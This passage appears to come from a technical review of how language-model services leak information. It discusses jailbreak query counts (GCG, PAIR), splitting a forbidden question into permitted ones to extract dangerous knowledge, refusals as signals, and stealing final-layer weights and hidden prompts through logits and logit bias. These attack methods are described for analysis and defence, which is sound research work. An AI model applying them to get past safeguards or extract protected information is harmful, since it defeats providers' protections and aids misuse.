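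The fixed attack paraphrased a starting request until a version worked, without using the replies. The two adaptive attacks, GCG and PAIR, used each reply to choose the next attempt. GCG adjusts text added to the request according to how the model's probabilities shift, and PAIR has a second model rewrite the request after a refusal. All attacks stopped at 2,000 queries.

### The reported results

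According to the abstract, attackers who saw only answers needed about a thousand queries. Adding logits reduced this to about a hundred, and adding the reasoning reduced it to a few dozen. Other sections give somewhat different figures. In the results section, logits and reasoning together cut the number by "roughly one order of magnitude", while in the conclusion the median for jailbreaks falls from thousands to tens. A median in the thousands is barely possible when attacks are capped at 2,000 queries. The paper also doesn't explain how attacks that hit the cap were counted. If they were counted as 2,000 queries or left out, the averages for answer-only attacks are too low, and the extra signals help attackers more than reported.

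To test the rule, Kaneko and Baldwin plotted the logarithm of the number of queries against the logarithm of the estimated leak and fitted a straight line. A slope of −1 means doubling the leak halves the number of queries. The table gives the slopes, averaged over targets, and the smallest p-value from any one target. A small p-value is evidence that the slope differs from −1.

| Model | Slope, adaptive attacks | Smallest p-value | Slope, fixed attack |
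|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | −1.00 | 0.978 | −0.32 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −1.03 | 0.854 | −0.22 |
| OLMo 2 32B | −0.98 | 0.881 | 0.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.98 | 0.230 | 0.11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.97 | 0.393 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −1.03 | 0.039 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o mini | −1.01 | 0.459 | 0.26 |

DeepSeek-R1's adaptive p-value is 0.039, contrary to the text's claim that all of them exceed 0.05. This is weak evidence against the rule, because with 17 combinations of model and target, chance would produce about one p-value this low.

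The high p-values are stranger. If the smallest of the three is 0.978, all three are at least that high, which would happen about once in 94,000 tries if the true slope were −1 and the tests were independent. The tests may share errors, the standard errors may be too large, or the column may not contain what its caption describes. Kaneko and Baldwin's supplementary code could settle the question.

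For the fixed attack, the smallest p-value is below 0.001 for every model. Where a model was tested with three targets, this shows only that at least one slope differs from −1. The design would also lead one to expect a flat line because, as the paper notes, the paraphraser doesn't use logits, so returning them can't reduce the number of queries it needs. The contrast shows that a signal helps only attackers who use it, which would be true under almost any theory.

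### Success rates can imitate the rule

A search that learns nothing from its failures also gives a slope close to −1. In such a search, the success rate alone determines both the bits leaked per query and the average number of queries needed. If one attempt in a thousand works, the success flag carries 0.0114 bits and the attacker needs a thousand attempts on average. If one in a hundred works, the flag carries 0.0808 bits and the attacker needs a hundred. The leak is 7.1 times larger and the number of queries is 10 times smaller, so the slope is −1/log₁₀(7.1), or about −1.2.

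For jailbreaks, all four disclosure regimes include the answer, which alone determines the flag, so at a given success rate s the true leak is h(s) in each. The estimate can differ between regimes only if the success rate differs or if the flag is easier for the critic to detect in one than in another. System prompts and articles are less clear-cut, because success there depends on a comparison with a hidden original, and the extra signals could carry information about how close the match is.

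The paper also reports that no adaptive attack needed fewer than log(1/ε)/I queries. A blind search would also pass this test whenever most of its attempts fail. For an error of 0.001 and a success rate of 1%, for example, it needs 688 queries, while the formula gives 123.

Still, the slope of −1.2 differs from −1, and the reported slopes look precise. DeepSeek-R1's slope and p-value imply a standard error of at most about 0.02. If the leakage estimates were exact, that would rule out success rates as the whole explanation. But the estimates are least reliable where successes are rare. At one success per thousand replies, a set of 1,000 replies has a 37% chance of containing none, so the critic may have few or no successes to learn from. If it understated the smallest leaks by about 30%, correcting this would move the slope from −1.2 to −1. Whether this happened is unknown, because the paper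 doesn't report which queries supplied the pairs for the critic or the success rate per attempt.

As a simple control, the experimenters could have given the attacker logits from an unrelated query and left everything else unchanged. If the attack had been just as fast, that would have shown that the real logits were not what helped. They could also have checked whether 1/s predicts the number of queries better than 1/I does. According to the paper's checklist, the conclusion covers limitations, but the conclusion mentions only the worry that the bounds might help attackers.

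It is also unclear what counted as a query in the adaptive attacks. When logits were missing, GCG estimated the probabilities by drawing repeated samples. Estimating a probability near one half to within 0.05 takes about 100 samples, so a service that returns the number directly saves the attacker many samples. This helps the attacker choose which change to the request to try next, a benefit that I(Z;T) for the success flag doesn't measure. The paper also describes GCG as testing every candidate token at each position. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one position would take 50 times the 2,000-query cap if each test were a query, so either the list of candidates was much shorter or the count left out most tests.

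Kaneko and Baldwin conclude that keeping leakage below one bit per query forces attackers to make many queries. But a success flag holds at most one bit, so no service can leak more than one bit about the flag, even one that complies with every other harmful request. They also warn in the same sentence that leaking even a fraction of a bit makes attacks feasible, which applies to any leak below one bit.

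### Most of the reasoning came from a prompt

Only one of the seven models, DeepSeek-R1, had been trained to write a reasoning trace before answering. The experimenters got traces from GPT-4o mini and the OLMo models by asking them to think step by step. The paper does not explain how they got traces from Llama 4.

Asking the model to reason changes its input as well as its output. A model asked to reason through a question may comply more often, even if nobody reads the reasoning. Comparing answers alone with answers plus reasoning therefore mixes the effect of generating the reasoning with the effect of showing it. A provider deciding whether to hide a trace needs to know only the effect of showing it, because its model will generate the trace either way. An experimenter could isolate that effect by having the model reason in both conditions and showing the attacker the trace in only one.

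In these experiments, the only evidence about the kind of reasoning that providers hide today comes from one model and one target, DeepSeek-R1 on refused content. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) supports the general concern but does not test the rule. It reports that between 3% and 49% of complete replies from models with a thinking mode leaked protected records in the reasoning but not in the answer.

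### Less randomness can reduce or increase leakage

Kaneko and Baldwin also varied how randomly the models chose their words. They lowered the decoding temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 and, separately, the nucleus sampling threshold from 0.95 to 0.5. Nucleus sampling draws only from the most likely tokens, using just enough of them for their total probability to reach the threshold. Each point in their plots averages all seven models. They report that slopes stayed near −1 and that less random replies leaked less and took more queries to attack. They call the increase in queries "exponential" but give no figures for it in the text.

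The paper describes the points as moving upward in parallel, whereas MBZUAI describes a shift from right to left, towards less leakage. The difference matters for the rule. If the points moved left and up along the same line, the rule held. If they moved straight up, attacks needed more queries at the same level of leakage, so the number of queries depends on something besides the bits leaked.

Lowering the decoding temperature can increase leakage. Suppose the assistant's first word, "yes" or "no", matches the refund rule with probability 0.6 at a temperature of 1.0. That word then leaks 0.029 bits about the rule. At 0.3, the probability rises to 0.794 and the leak to 0.267 bits, about nine times as much. At zero, the assistant always gives the likelier word, so one query reveals the rule.

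Lowering the decoding temperature helps the provider when a jailbreak depends on luck. If a model's choice between refusing and complying depended on a single token with a 1% chance of compliance, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 would reduce that chance to about one in 4.5 million. A low temperature suppresses rare outputs and makes likely ones more frequent, so its effect depends on which kind the attacker needs. Cui and colleagues tested an attack that gets assistants to disclose personal data held in their memory, and found that its success on GPT-5.4 stayed stable across temperatures.

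### An estimate from below is unsafe for a defender

Kaneko and Baldwin call their estimate conservative because it should not exceed the true leak. This suits a researcher who wants to show that a leak exists, but a provider needs an estimate that is not below the true leak. If each query can reveal at most 1.5 bits, recovering a 200-bit secret with a 5% error allowed takes at least 126 queries. If a critic's estimate is only 0.5 bits, the same calculation gives 378, and a provider that allows 300 queries will wrongly believe it has a safety margin.

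The estimates can also be too high, because MINE's guarantee of a lower bound applies to exact averages and experimenters have only samples. MINE subtracts the logarithm of an average. The logarithm of a sample average tends to fall below the logarithm of the true average, so MINE tends to subtract too little. *A Reverse Jensen Inequality Result with Application to Mutual Information Estimation* (2021) lists this bias among the method's known weaknesses. Taking the largest of three noisy estimates pushes the result up further. Kaneko and Baldwin's figures could therefore be too high or too low, and their paper offers no way to tell which.

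Larger leaks are harder to measure. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (2019) shows that the variance of the MINE and NWJ estimators can grow exponentially with the true mutual information, even with a perfect critic. To keep the variance steady, the batch size must grow like 2 to the power of the number of bits, which means around 4,000 pairs for a 12-bit voucher code. InfoNCE has low variance, but *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) points out that its estimate can never exceed the logarithm of the batch size. With Kaneko and Baldwin's batches of 32, that limit is 5 bits.

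A better estimator would not remove the difficulty. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved that, without assumptions about the distribution, no method can use n samples to guarantee with high confidence that the mutual information exceeds some multiple of log n. For example, suppose a service leaks its entire system prompt, so the leak equals the entropy of the prompts, and an auditor collects 10,000 prompts without finding a duplicate. Even if the prompts come from a much larger collection, 10,000 random draws from just 100 million prompts would also contain no duplicate about 60% of the time, so the auditor cannot confidently claim more than about 27 bits.

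Kaneko and Baldwin avoid this problem by measuring how much a reply leaks about a success flag, even when the target is a system prompt or an article. But their theory treats those two targets as long strings, and the number of bits a reply gives about a string differs from the number it gives about whether the attack has worked. For example, a reply that prints half the system prompt leaks a great deal about the prompt, but the flag still records a failure.

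### Upper bounds and classifiers

A defender would prefer an estimate from above. *CLUB* (2020) provides one that needs no critic if p(z|t), the probability of each signal given the target, is known:

mean of log p(z|t) over true pairs − mean of log p(z|t) over shuffled pairs

A provider can often calculate this probability for its own model. It puts a candidate secret into the system prompt, feeds in the reply and adds up the log-probabilities of the reply's tokens. An outside auditor who gets no token probabilities has to train an approximation, which can underestimate the leak.

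For the 60% assistant, CLUB gives 0.058 bits, a safe overestimate at twice the true leak. It is much less useful for strong leaks. If the tone agrees with the rule 99% of the time, the true leak is 0.92 bits, but CLUB gives 3.25 bits even though the secret holds only one bit. If the assistant always tells the truth, CLUB is infinite. The method therefore suits a provider that expects leaks to be weak and wants to confirm it. Even then, the result applies only to the query tested and the attacker's starting belief, so it doesn't supply C, the most that any query can reveal under any starting belief.

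When the secrets form a short list, an auditor can also train a classifier to guess the secret from the reply. The classifier's log-loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true secret. This is at least as large as the uncertainty that remains after seeing the reply, so H(T) minus the log-loss again estimates the leakage from below. *Information Leakage Detection Through Approximate Bayes-Optimal Prediction* (Gupta, Wever and Hüllermeier, 2025) uses both log-loss and accuracy in this way, and reports better results than existing methods on synthetic data and on data from encrypted web servers.

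Log-loss can greatly underestimate a leak, as results in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) show. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues gave eight commercial models random numbers to keep secret, asked them to do unrelated tasks, and trained decoders to guess the numbers from the text of the replies. A two-digit number holds 6.64 bits. For Grok 4, the lowest log-loss was 5.21 bits, which suggests a leak of only 1.4 bits. Yet the best decoder got 94.5% of the digits right, and by Fano's inequality that accuracy requires a leak of at least 5.7 bits. The decoders guessed well but assigned too little probability to their guesses, which raised the log-loss. These are the best results over many prompts and decoders on a small test set, so they somewhat overstate the decoders' performance, but that can't account for a fourfold gap.

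A classifier's accuracy is easier to interpret than a critic's score because it is the rate at which an attacker with the same classifier would guess correctly. That rate still depends on the model doing the guessing. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) showed a second model two stories, each written by a model given a different secret word, and asked it to match a word to its story. Accuracy above 50% shows a leak, but the 50% they found for short jokes shows only that this particular model couldn't detect one. When Fairoze and colleagues looked for personal facts in routine replies, an off-the-shelf model acting as judge scored 0.058 above chance, while a classifier trained on the target model's own replies scored 0.319.

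### No replication on newer models

No independent group appears to have published a test of the slope on other models. Cui and colleagues apply the formula to newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but they don't estimate the leak separately from the number of queries, so their results can't confirm the relation between the two. Fairoze and colleagues estimate leaks in bits on 2026 models but don't compare them with the number of queries an attack needs.

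Their method does fix a basic fault in the earlier design. Each secret is a random number that exists before the first query, so it is clear what T is, and its entropy is known. A replication could plant such numbers, return the same replies under each disclosure regime, and count the queries until the attacker names the number correctly. A provider could run this test on its own model and calculate the leak directly from p(z|t), without a critic.

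## What can be learned from answers and refusals alone?

A service that returns only text, with no token probabilities or reasoning, can still leak information in two ways. An attacker can combine answers that are harmless one by one into an answer the model would have refused to give, and can learn from a refusal that a question came close to something protected. A provider can reduce both leaks, but the known methods also withhold answers from honest users.

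### Forbidden knowledge from permitted answers

A model that refuses to help plan a fraud will usually still explain how to win a stranger's trust, which is also useful to nurses, and answer other ordinary questions that a fraudster needs answered. In *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) use the term "inferential adversary" for an attacker who splits a forbidden question into permitted ones, asks them in separate conversations and infers the forbidden answer from the replies.

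They contrast the inferential adversary with a security adversary, who tries to force the model to produce a forbidden output, as in a jailbreak. A provider can check for that by comparing each output with a rule, and a model that never breaks the rule is secure in this sense. But every reply the inferential adversary needs may pass the same check, so even a model that nobody can jailbreak could supply the pieces of a forbidden answer.

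Glukhov and colleagues instead measure how much the attacker's beliefs change. Let b₀ be the probability that the attacker gives to the correct answer before the attack, and b₁ the probability afterwards. The impermissible information leakage is

b₁ · log₂(b₁/b₀)

The logarithm measures how much more likely the attacker now thinks the correct answer is. Multiplying by b₁ reduces the score if the attacker still doubts that answer. For example, rises from 10% to 90% and from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, so the logarithm is 3.17 bits in each case. After the multiplication, the first scores 2.85 bits and the second 0.03.

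In one of their test cases, a small attacking model, Mistral 7B, initially gave the correct answer to a multiple-choice biology question a probability of 10%, and a wrong answer 84%. After it sent three narrower questions to a larger model, its probability for the correct answer rose to 98.5%, a leakage of 3.25 bits. A jailbreak on the same question raised that probability to 80%, a leakage of 2.4 bits. The jailbroken reply also looked safe, so even a jailbreak can succeed without producing an output that breaks the rules.

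Impermissible leakage is an average over random replies and a sum over dangerous answers. Unlike mutual information, it excludes changes in the attacker's beliefs about harmless answers. Suppose an attacker starts with four equally likely options and ends up certain of a wrong one. The attacker's uncertainty has fallen by 2 bits, but the impermissible leakage is zero because the attacker has learned nothing dangerous.

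### What the 2024 experiments found

Glukhov and colleagues took their questions from WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. They kept only the questions that automatic safety filters flagged as unsafe, so that asking them directly would fail. The attacking model could send up to six queries and received no reply to any that a filter flagged. For comparison, they adapted PAIR, a jailbreak method in which a second model repeatedly rewrites the request.

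The published paper shows its main results only in charts, but the preprint, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024), gives numbers for a smaller experiment. The experiment used 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions, with two smaller models attacking Llama 3.1 70B. The table shows the average leakage, with its standard error, and the average number of times a filter flagged something per attack.

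| Attack | Attacking model | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Flags per attack, biology / chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the question | Mistral 7B | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.48 ± 0.10 | 0.34 / 0.30 |
| Splitting the question | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.38 ± 0.05 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
| PAIR | Mistral 7B | 0.43 ± 0.12 | 0.32 ± 0.12 | 1.15 / 2.07 |
| PAIR | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.13 / 0.58 |

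The preprint does not state the base of its logarithm. If it is the natural logarithm, an attacker whose confidence in the correct answer rose from 25% to 81% would score a leakage of 0.95. If it is base 2, a rise from 25% to 67% would give the same score.

Splitting the question leaked more on average in all four comparisons, and the filters flagged it less often. The difference in leakage was statistically significant in all but one, Mistral 7B on chemistry, where the p-value was 0.317 and the difference could easily be chance.

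The published experiment was larger, with 126 biology, 283 chemistry and 335 computer-security questions. It used three attacking models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo) and four target models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, DeRTa (which had extra training in refusing) and a version of Llama 3.1 70B that had unlearned dangerous material. On average, splitting the question beat PAIR here too.

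It also kept its advantage against the model that had unlearned, although that model's score on WMDP had fallen from 66% to 37.5%, where guessing would give 25%. This is weaker evidence against unlearning than it seems, because the researchers applied unlearning only to biology and computer security. The model still answered 54% of chemistry questions correctly, down from 64%, so an average over all three subjects includes one in which it had kept most of its knowledge.

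Neither version reports a run in which the attacking model answered its own narrower questions. Such a run would show how much of the gain came from the larger model and how much from working through the problem in steps. The published paper reports how often an attacker's wrong answer became right, but not how often a right answer became wrong. Random changes in the attacker's answers would therefore also raise the reported rate.

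The attack often failed because the attacking model wrote poor questions. Some left out necessary context, such as the program whose output they asked about. Others repeated the forbidden question, because it asked for a single fact, such as a dangerous dose, and could not be split into useful smaller questions. The attack therefore works best on questions that call for reasoning.

All of these models date from 2024, so the results may not hold for models from 2026. Glukhov and colleagues expect better attacking models to generate better questions, but such models also start with more knowledge, which leaves them less to gain. Fairoze and colleagues found in 2026 that newer models still leak secrets through text alone, but the secrets in their experiments were random numbers, not dangerous knowledge.

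### A cap on leakage, and its price

Glukhov and colleagues propose information censorship, a limit on the average impermissible leakage over a given number of queries. The limit must hold for the worst choice of queries and for every attacker in a chosen set, where attackers differ in what they already believe.

One way to meet it is randomised response, adapted from a technique that protects people who answer sensitive survey questions. For each query, the service returns the model's real reply with probability r and otherwise an empty or other safe reply. If the cap is L bits per query, the provider sets

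r = L / (the largest average leakage that any one query can cause)

or r = 1 if the result is larger than that. Safe replies leak nothing, so the average leakage falls in proportion to r. If safe replies are also useless to honest users, the usefulness of the service falls in the same proportion.

If a forbidden question has four equally likely answers and one real reply settles it, that reply leaks 1 × log₂(1/0.25) = 2 bits. To cap leakage at 0.1 bits per query, a provider must set r to 0.1/2, or 5%, and honest users then lose 95% of the value of the service. The next table also shows what happens if the attacker asks six times and the service makes a fresh random choice each time.

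| Cap per query | Real replies, and usefulness kept | Chance the attacker gets the answer in six queries | Average leakage after six queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 100% | 100% | 2 bits |
| 1 bit | 50% | 98% | 1.97 bits |
| 0.5 bits | 25% | 82% | 1.64 bits |
| 0.1 bits | 5% | 26% | 0.53 bits |
| 0.02 bits | 1% | 6% | 0.12 bits |

At a cap of 1 bit, honest users lose half the replies, while the cap hardly hinders an attacker with six queries. At 0.1 bits, six queries leak less than 6 × 0.1 = 0.6 bits on average, but about a quarter of attackers still get the whole answer. An honest user can also ask again, but needs 20 attempts on average. The provider could make one random choice per question and reuse it, so that repeating the question doesn't help, but then an attacker or an honest user could reword the question.

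Randomised response is a crude method, and a better one might cost less. Glukhov and colleagues therefore also derive a limit for every method that meets the cap. The information an honest user gains from a reply is at most

L + H(user's answer | attacker's answer) + (what the reply reveals about permitted answers)

where the middle term is the uncertainty an honest user would still have after learning the answer to the attacker's question. A doctor who asks about a lethal dose in order to treat a patient wants the same fact as a poisoner. For the doctor the middle term is zero, and the cap restricts both of them. A gardener asking about roses would learn almost nothing from the poisoner's answer, so the middle term is large and the limit has no practical effect.

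The theorem thus proves an unavoidable loss of usefulness only where honest and dangerous questions overlap. Randomised response can reduce usefulness far more, because the most dangerous question determines r for every query that gets a randomised response. A provider could exempt questions it knows are harmless, but an inferential adversary relies on questions that look harmless.

### The cap does not add up safely

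According to another of their theorems, the leakage over N queries is at most N·L plus a term for how much the replies depend on one another. That term counts dependence only when a forbidden answer is true, and a small example shows that this is not enough for the bound to hold.

Suppose the travel company wants to hide that it allows late refunds, and a customer thinks there is a 50% chance that it does. If the rule forbids late refunds, the assistant picks a friendly or curt tone at random and uses it for two successive replies. If the rule allows them, the assistant picks a tone at random for each reply. A single reply is friendly half the time under either rule, so it leaks nothing. But two replies with different tones prove that the company allows late refunds, even though the theorem limits two replies to 0.02 bits when the cap is 0.01 bits per query.

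The tones differ a quarter of the time, and this raises the customer's belief from one half to certainty. Otherwise the belief falls to one third. The average leakage is

¼ × 1 × log₂(1/½) + ¾ × ⅓ × log₂(⅓/½) = 0.25 − 0.146 = 0.104 bits

or about five times the supposed limit. Replies that reveal nothing separately can thus reveal something together, which is the very danger that information censorship should contain.

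The cap also applies to sets of questions fixed in advance. In the experiments, the attacking model wrote three questions, read the replies and then wrote three more. To guarantee protection against this attack, a provider would have to bound the leakage over whole conversations in which each question can depend on earlier replies.

### Why a refusal is a signal

Refusals were a problem for statistical databases long before language models. Such a database holds private values and answers queries about totals, maximums and other summaries. A program called an auditor refuses a query if the true answer, combined with earlier ones, would reveal somebody's value. But the refusal itself can reveal the value, a problem that *Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) addressed.

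Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, give an example credited to Nissim. A database holds three private numbers. A user asks for their total and learns that it is 15. The user then asks for the largest, and the auditor refuses. The largest can't be less than 5, because the average is 5. If it were more than 5, the user wouldn't know which of the three numbers it was, so the auditor would have answered. The refusal therefore reveals that all three numbers are 5.

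Refusals can also leak information when combined with later answers. In another of Shmatikov's examples, each number lies between 0 and 100, and the auditor must stop users from learning any of them to within 1. It refuses to give the total of the first two numbers, so the user can infer that both are close to 0 or both are close to 100. It then reveals that the second and third add up to 50. This rules out a second number close to 100, so the first two must be close to 0 and the third close to 50. An auditor that takes into account its past answers but not its past refusals will miss this leak.

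The auditor can solve this problem by deciding whether to answer without looking at the true answer. A simulatable auditor uses only the earlier queries, their answers and the new query, all of which the user already knows. The user could have predicted each refusal and so learns nothing from it. In the example with a total of 15, the auditor would have to refuse to give the largest number whatever the values were, because all three numbers could be 5. Users would then lose a safe answer when the numbers were 3, 5 and 7.

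A filter that reads a language model's draft reply to decide whether to block it resembles the auditor that looks at the true answer. Suppose the travel company's hidden prompt sets the largest discount at 5, 10, 15 or 20%, and the assistant must never confirm the figure. A customer asks whether it is 10%. If the assistant says "no" to every wrong guess and refuses to comment on the right one, the refusal means "yes". If the four figures are equally likely, the exchange leaks 0.81 bits on average, the same as a truthful answer would.

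The assistant can prevent this by refusing to comment on any guess. A filter that reads only the question makes that easier, because its decision can't depend on a draft reply. Its refusals can still reveal the provider's rules if those are secret, and the hidden prompt if the filter's settings depend on it.

Randomised response only partly avoids the problem. The proof of its leakage cap assumes that an attacker learns nothing from a safe reply, which is true of refusals the service issues at random. But the model also refuses some questions because of their content, and a customer sees the same empty reply in both cases.

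In the discount example, suppose the service returns half of the assistant's real replies. A right guess always produces a refusal, and a wrong guess produces one half the time. After a refusal, the customer's belief in the guessed figure rises from 25% to 40%. If the service returns only 5% of real replies, the belief rises to just 26%. Random refusals hide meaningful ones well only when the service withholds most of its answers.

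### Who decides what is harmful?

Counting bits of harmful knowledge requires a list of what is harmful and a description of what the attacker already knows. A database owner can usually supply the list. *Secure Databases* (1979) defined the problem using a set of stored values that a particular user is not allowed to know. A model's provider has no such set, and people disagree about what one should contain.

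Glukhov and colleagues represent harmful knowledge as a set of questions, each with its dangerous answers, and take that set as given. The preprint used one safety filter to select questions for its experiments. The published version added a second and included any question that either filter flagged, which increased the biology questions from 35 to 126 and the chemistry questions from 64 to 283. The experts behind WMDP had not considered the individual questions explicitly dangerous, so both lists reflect the filters' standards. Such a set is even harder to define for open-ended requests, since nobody can list every text that would count as working malware.

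One proposed measure of leakage partly accounts for what an attacker already knows. It compares each attacker's final belief with that attacker's starting belief, so repeating what the attacker already knew doesn't count as leakage. To give a guarantee, it takes the worst case over a collection of possible attackers. The comparison works well in experiments where the attacker is a model, because researchers can read the model's beliefs from its token probabilities, but they can't do this for a person.

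The worst case depends strongly on which attackers are in the collection. A reply that settles a question leaks 0.15 bits to an attacker who was already 90% sure of the answer, 2 bits to one who was 25% sure and almost 10 bits to one who gave it a one-in-a-thousand chance. With a cap of 0.1 bits, randomised response would return 66% of real replies if the provider considered only the first attacker, 5% if it added the second and 1% if it added the third. The least informed attacker therefore determines how useful the service is to everyone. But the number of bits leaked doesn't measure danger, since an expert who lacks one last fact may be far more dangerous than a beginner who learns ten bits but can't use them.

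The objection is much stronger against the guarantee than against the experiments. To compare two attacks or two defences, researchers need only a fixed set of questions and a named attacking model, and others can repeat the test with different questions. A guarantee would require the provider to identify every dangerous question and every plausible attacker in advance.

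## What do token probabilities add?

Token probabilities can reveal the size of a model's final layer, most of that layer's content and the exact wording of many user prompts, usually far faster than answers alone do. In published tests, they helped much less with recovering system prompts. The risk also depends on whether users can adjust the scores of individual tokens, because those adjustments expose probabilities that the service doesn't display.

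### Why the scores fit in a smaller space

Before choosing each token, a model condenses the text so far into a hidden vector h, a list of d numbers. The number d is the model's width, also called its embedding size. The final layer is a matrix W with one row of d weights for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. The logit of token i is

s_i = W_i1·h_1 + W_i2·h_2 + … + W_id·h_d

V is usually much larger than d. In LLaMA 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, d is 4,096 and V is 32,000. All 32,000 scores therefore depend on 4,096 numbers, and every list of scores the model can produce lies in a 4,096-dimensional part of a 32,000-dimensional space.

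A toy model with d = 2 and V = 4 shows how this reveals the width. Let the four rows of W be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The scores are then h₁, h₂, h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂.

| Query | Hidden vector, which the attacker can't see | Scores returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2, 1, 3, 1 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0, 1, 1, −1 |
| 3 | (1, 3) | 1, 3, 4, −2 |

The third list is half the first plus two and a half times the second, so it adds no new direction. The rank of the collected lists, which is the number of independent directions among them, reaches 2 after two queries and stays there however many more the attacker sends. An attacker who knows nothing about W can therefore conclude that d = 2, and can then work out the last two scores of any new output from the first two.

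Services return log-probabilities instead of logits. The two differ by the same amount for every token, so subtracting one token's log-probability from all the others cancels that amount, and the same counting works.

Real models round their numbers, so no output is an exact combination of earlier ones. Attackers instead calculate singular values, which measure how far the outputs spread in each direction, and look for a sharp drop. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tried this on six open models and estimated the width to within one dimension on five. On GPT-2 Small they found 757 dimensions instead of 768, because 11 contribute almost nothing at the model's usual precision.

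The same outputs reveal W, but only up to a change of coordinates. In the toy model, doubling h₁ everywhere and halving the first column of W leaves every score unchanged, so no number of queries could distinguish the two versions. In LLaMA 7B, the final layer has about 131 million weights (4,096 × 32,000), only roughly 2% of the model. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers, because those are not linear.

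### What attackers learned in 2024

The danger of precise scores was known before large language models existed. Carlini and colleagues trace research on model stealing to a 2016 paper by Florian Tramèr and colleagues, *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. Suppose a simple classifier adds up ten weighted measurements and a constant, then converts the sum to a probability. The log-odds are a linear function with 11 unknowns, the ten weights and the constant, so 11 exact probabilities for well-chosen inputs determine all of them. If the classifier returned only "yes" or "no", each reply would carry at most 1 bit, so learning the 11 numbers to 20 bits each would take at least 220 replies.

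With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues used their attack to recover the widths of five models that the company offered on 1 January 2024. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish two of them.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
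| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The attacks cost little money but required many queries. Finding the width of ada took up to 2 million queries, and finding the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models took up to 40 million. According to the paper's text, copying the layer worked on all five models, but the results table marks that attack as not carried out on the last three, to protect their weights, so the evidence for copied weights comes from ada and babbage.

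Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated the width of a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs in February 2024 and found the drop in singular values between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because designers often choose powers of two and about 500 faulty outputs would explain the excess. The measurement itself supports only an upper limit of about 4,650. The argument from powers of two is weak, because babbage-002 has a width of 1,536. Their suggestion that the model had about 7 billion active parameters depends on the guessed width and on the model having ordinary proportions.

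### How users read probabilities that the service didn't show

OpenAI's API returned only the five most likely tokens at each position. It also let callers raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens. Developers use this setting, called logit bias, to block unwanted words or keep output in a fixed format. An attacker could raise the logits of unlikely tokens to bring them into the top five, then work out their original scores.

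Each query revealed four new tokens this way, so a full output over a vocabulary of 100,000 took 25,000 queries. Low rank means that later outputs take far fewer. As in the toy model, an attacker who has collected d independent outputs can fill in the rest of a new one from d of its scores. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that this takes about 800 queries per new output for a model of width 4,096. Collecting the first 4,096 outputs takes about 100 million queries, but one person can do it once and publish the result.

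After Carlini and colleagues disclosed the attack, OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the log-probabilities it displayed, and Google also changed its API. These changes stopped the most efficient attacks, but a caller who can adjust token scores can still recover logits when a service returns no probabilities, by observing which token the model outputs after each adjustment. The best attack of this kind needed 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times as many as before the change.

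Carlini and colleagues also calculated the minimum number of queries such attacks need. They divided the number of bits in the scores by the most bits one reply can carry, the same reasoning that gives a sound bound for long secrets. If a caller can adjust 300 tokens at once, a reply shows which of about 300 tokens scored highest after the adjustment, so it carries at most 8.2 bits. Locating one logit within a range of 100, to 18 binary places, takes 24.6 bits. The minimum is therefore 3.0 queries per logit, not far below the 3.7 they achieved.

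This minimum assumes that the logits are independent, but the low-rank structure makes them dependent. For a model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an attacker who already holds a full set of earlier outputs needs only about 4% of the scores in a new output to calculate the rest, so the minimum no longer applies to the output as a whole. As with the voucher codes, how much an attacker learns from each query depends on what they already know.

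The geometry still holds for any model with a linear final layer narrower than its vocabulary. But the attacks depend on what each service allows, and many services now return no probabilities. By mid-2025, some providers had withdrawn logit bias but others still offered it (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025, *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*). The published widths are for older models and don't indicate the size of current ones.

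### Recovering a hidden prompt

Every word of a prompt can influence the hidden vector, so the next token's probabilities may carry traces of much earlier text. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Language Model Inversion* by replacing one word with a synonym in each of 100 Wikipedia passages. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions before and after the change was smaller when the replaced word was further back, but the stored probabilities still differed in many of their binary digits. Much of the trace was in unlikely tokens, which the divergence gives little weight.

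They then trained a second model, called an inverter, on 2.3 million instructions to write out a hidden prompt from the probabilities for the single token that follows it. Nazir and colleagues later gave an inverter the probabilities for many successive tokens. The table shows how often each method recovered a prompt to Llama 2 Chat 7B word for word.

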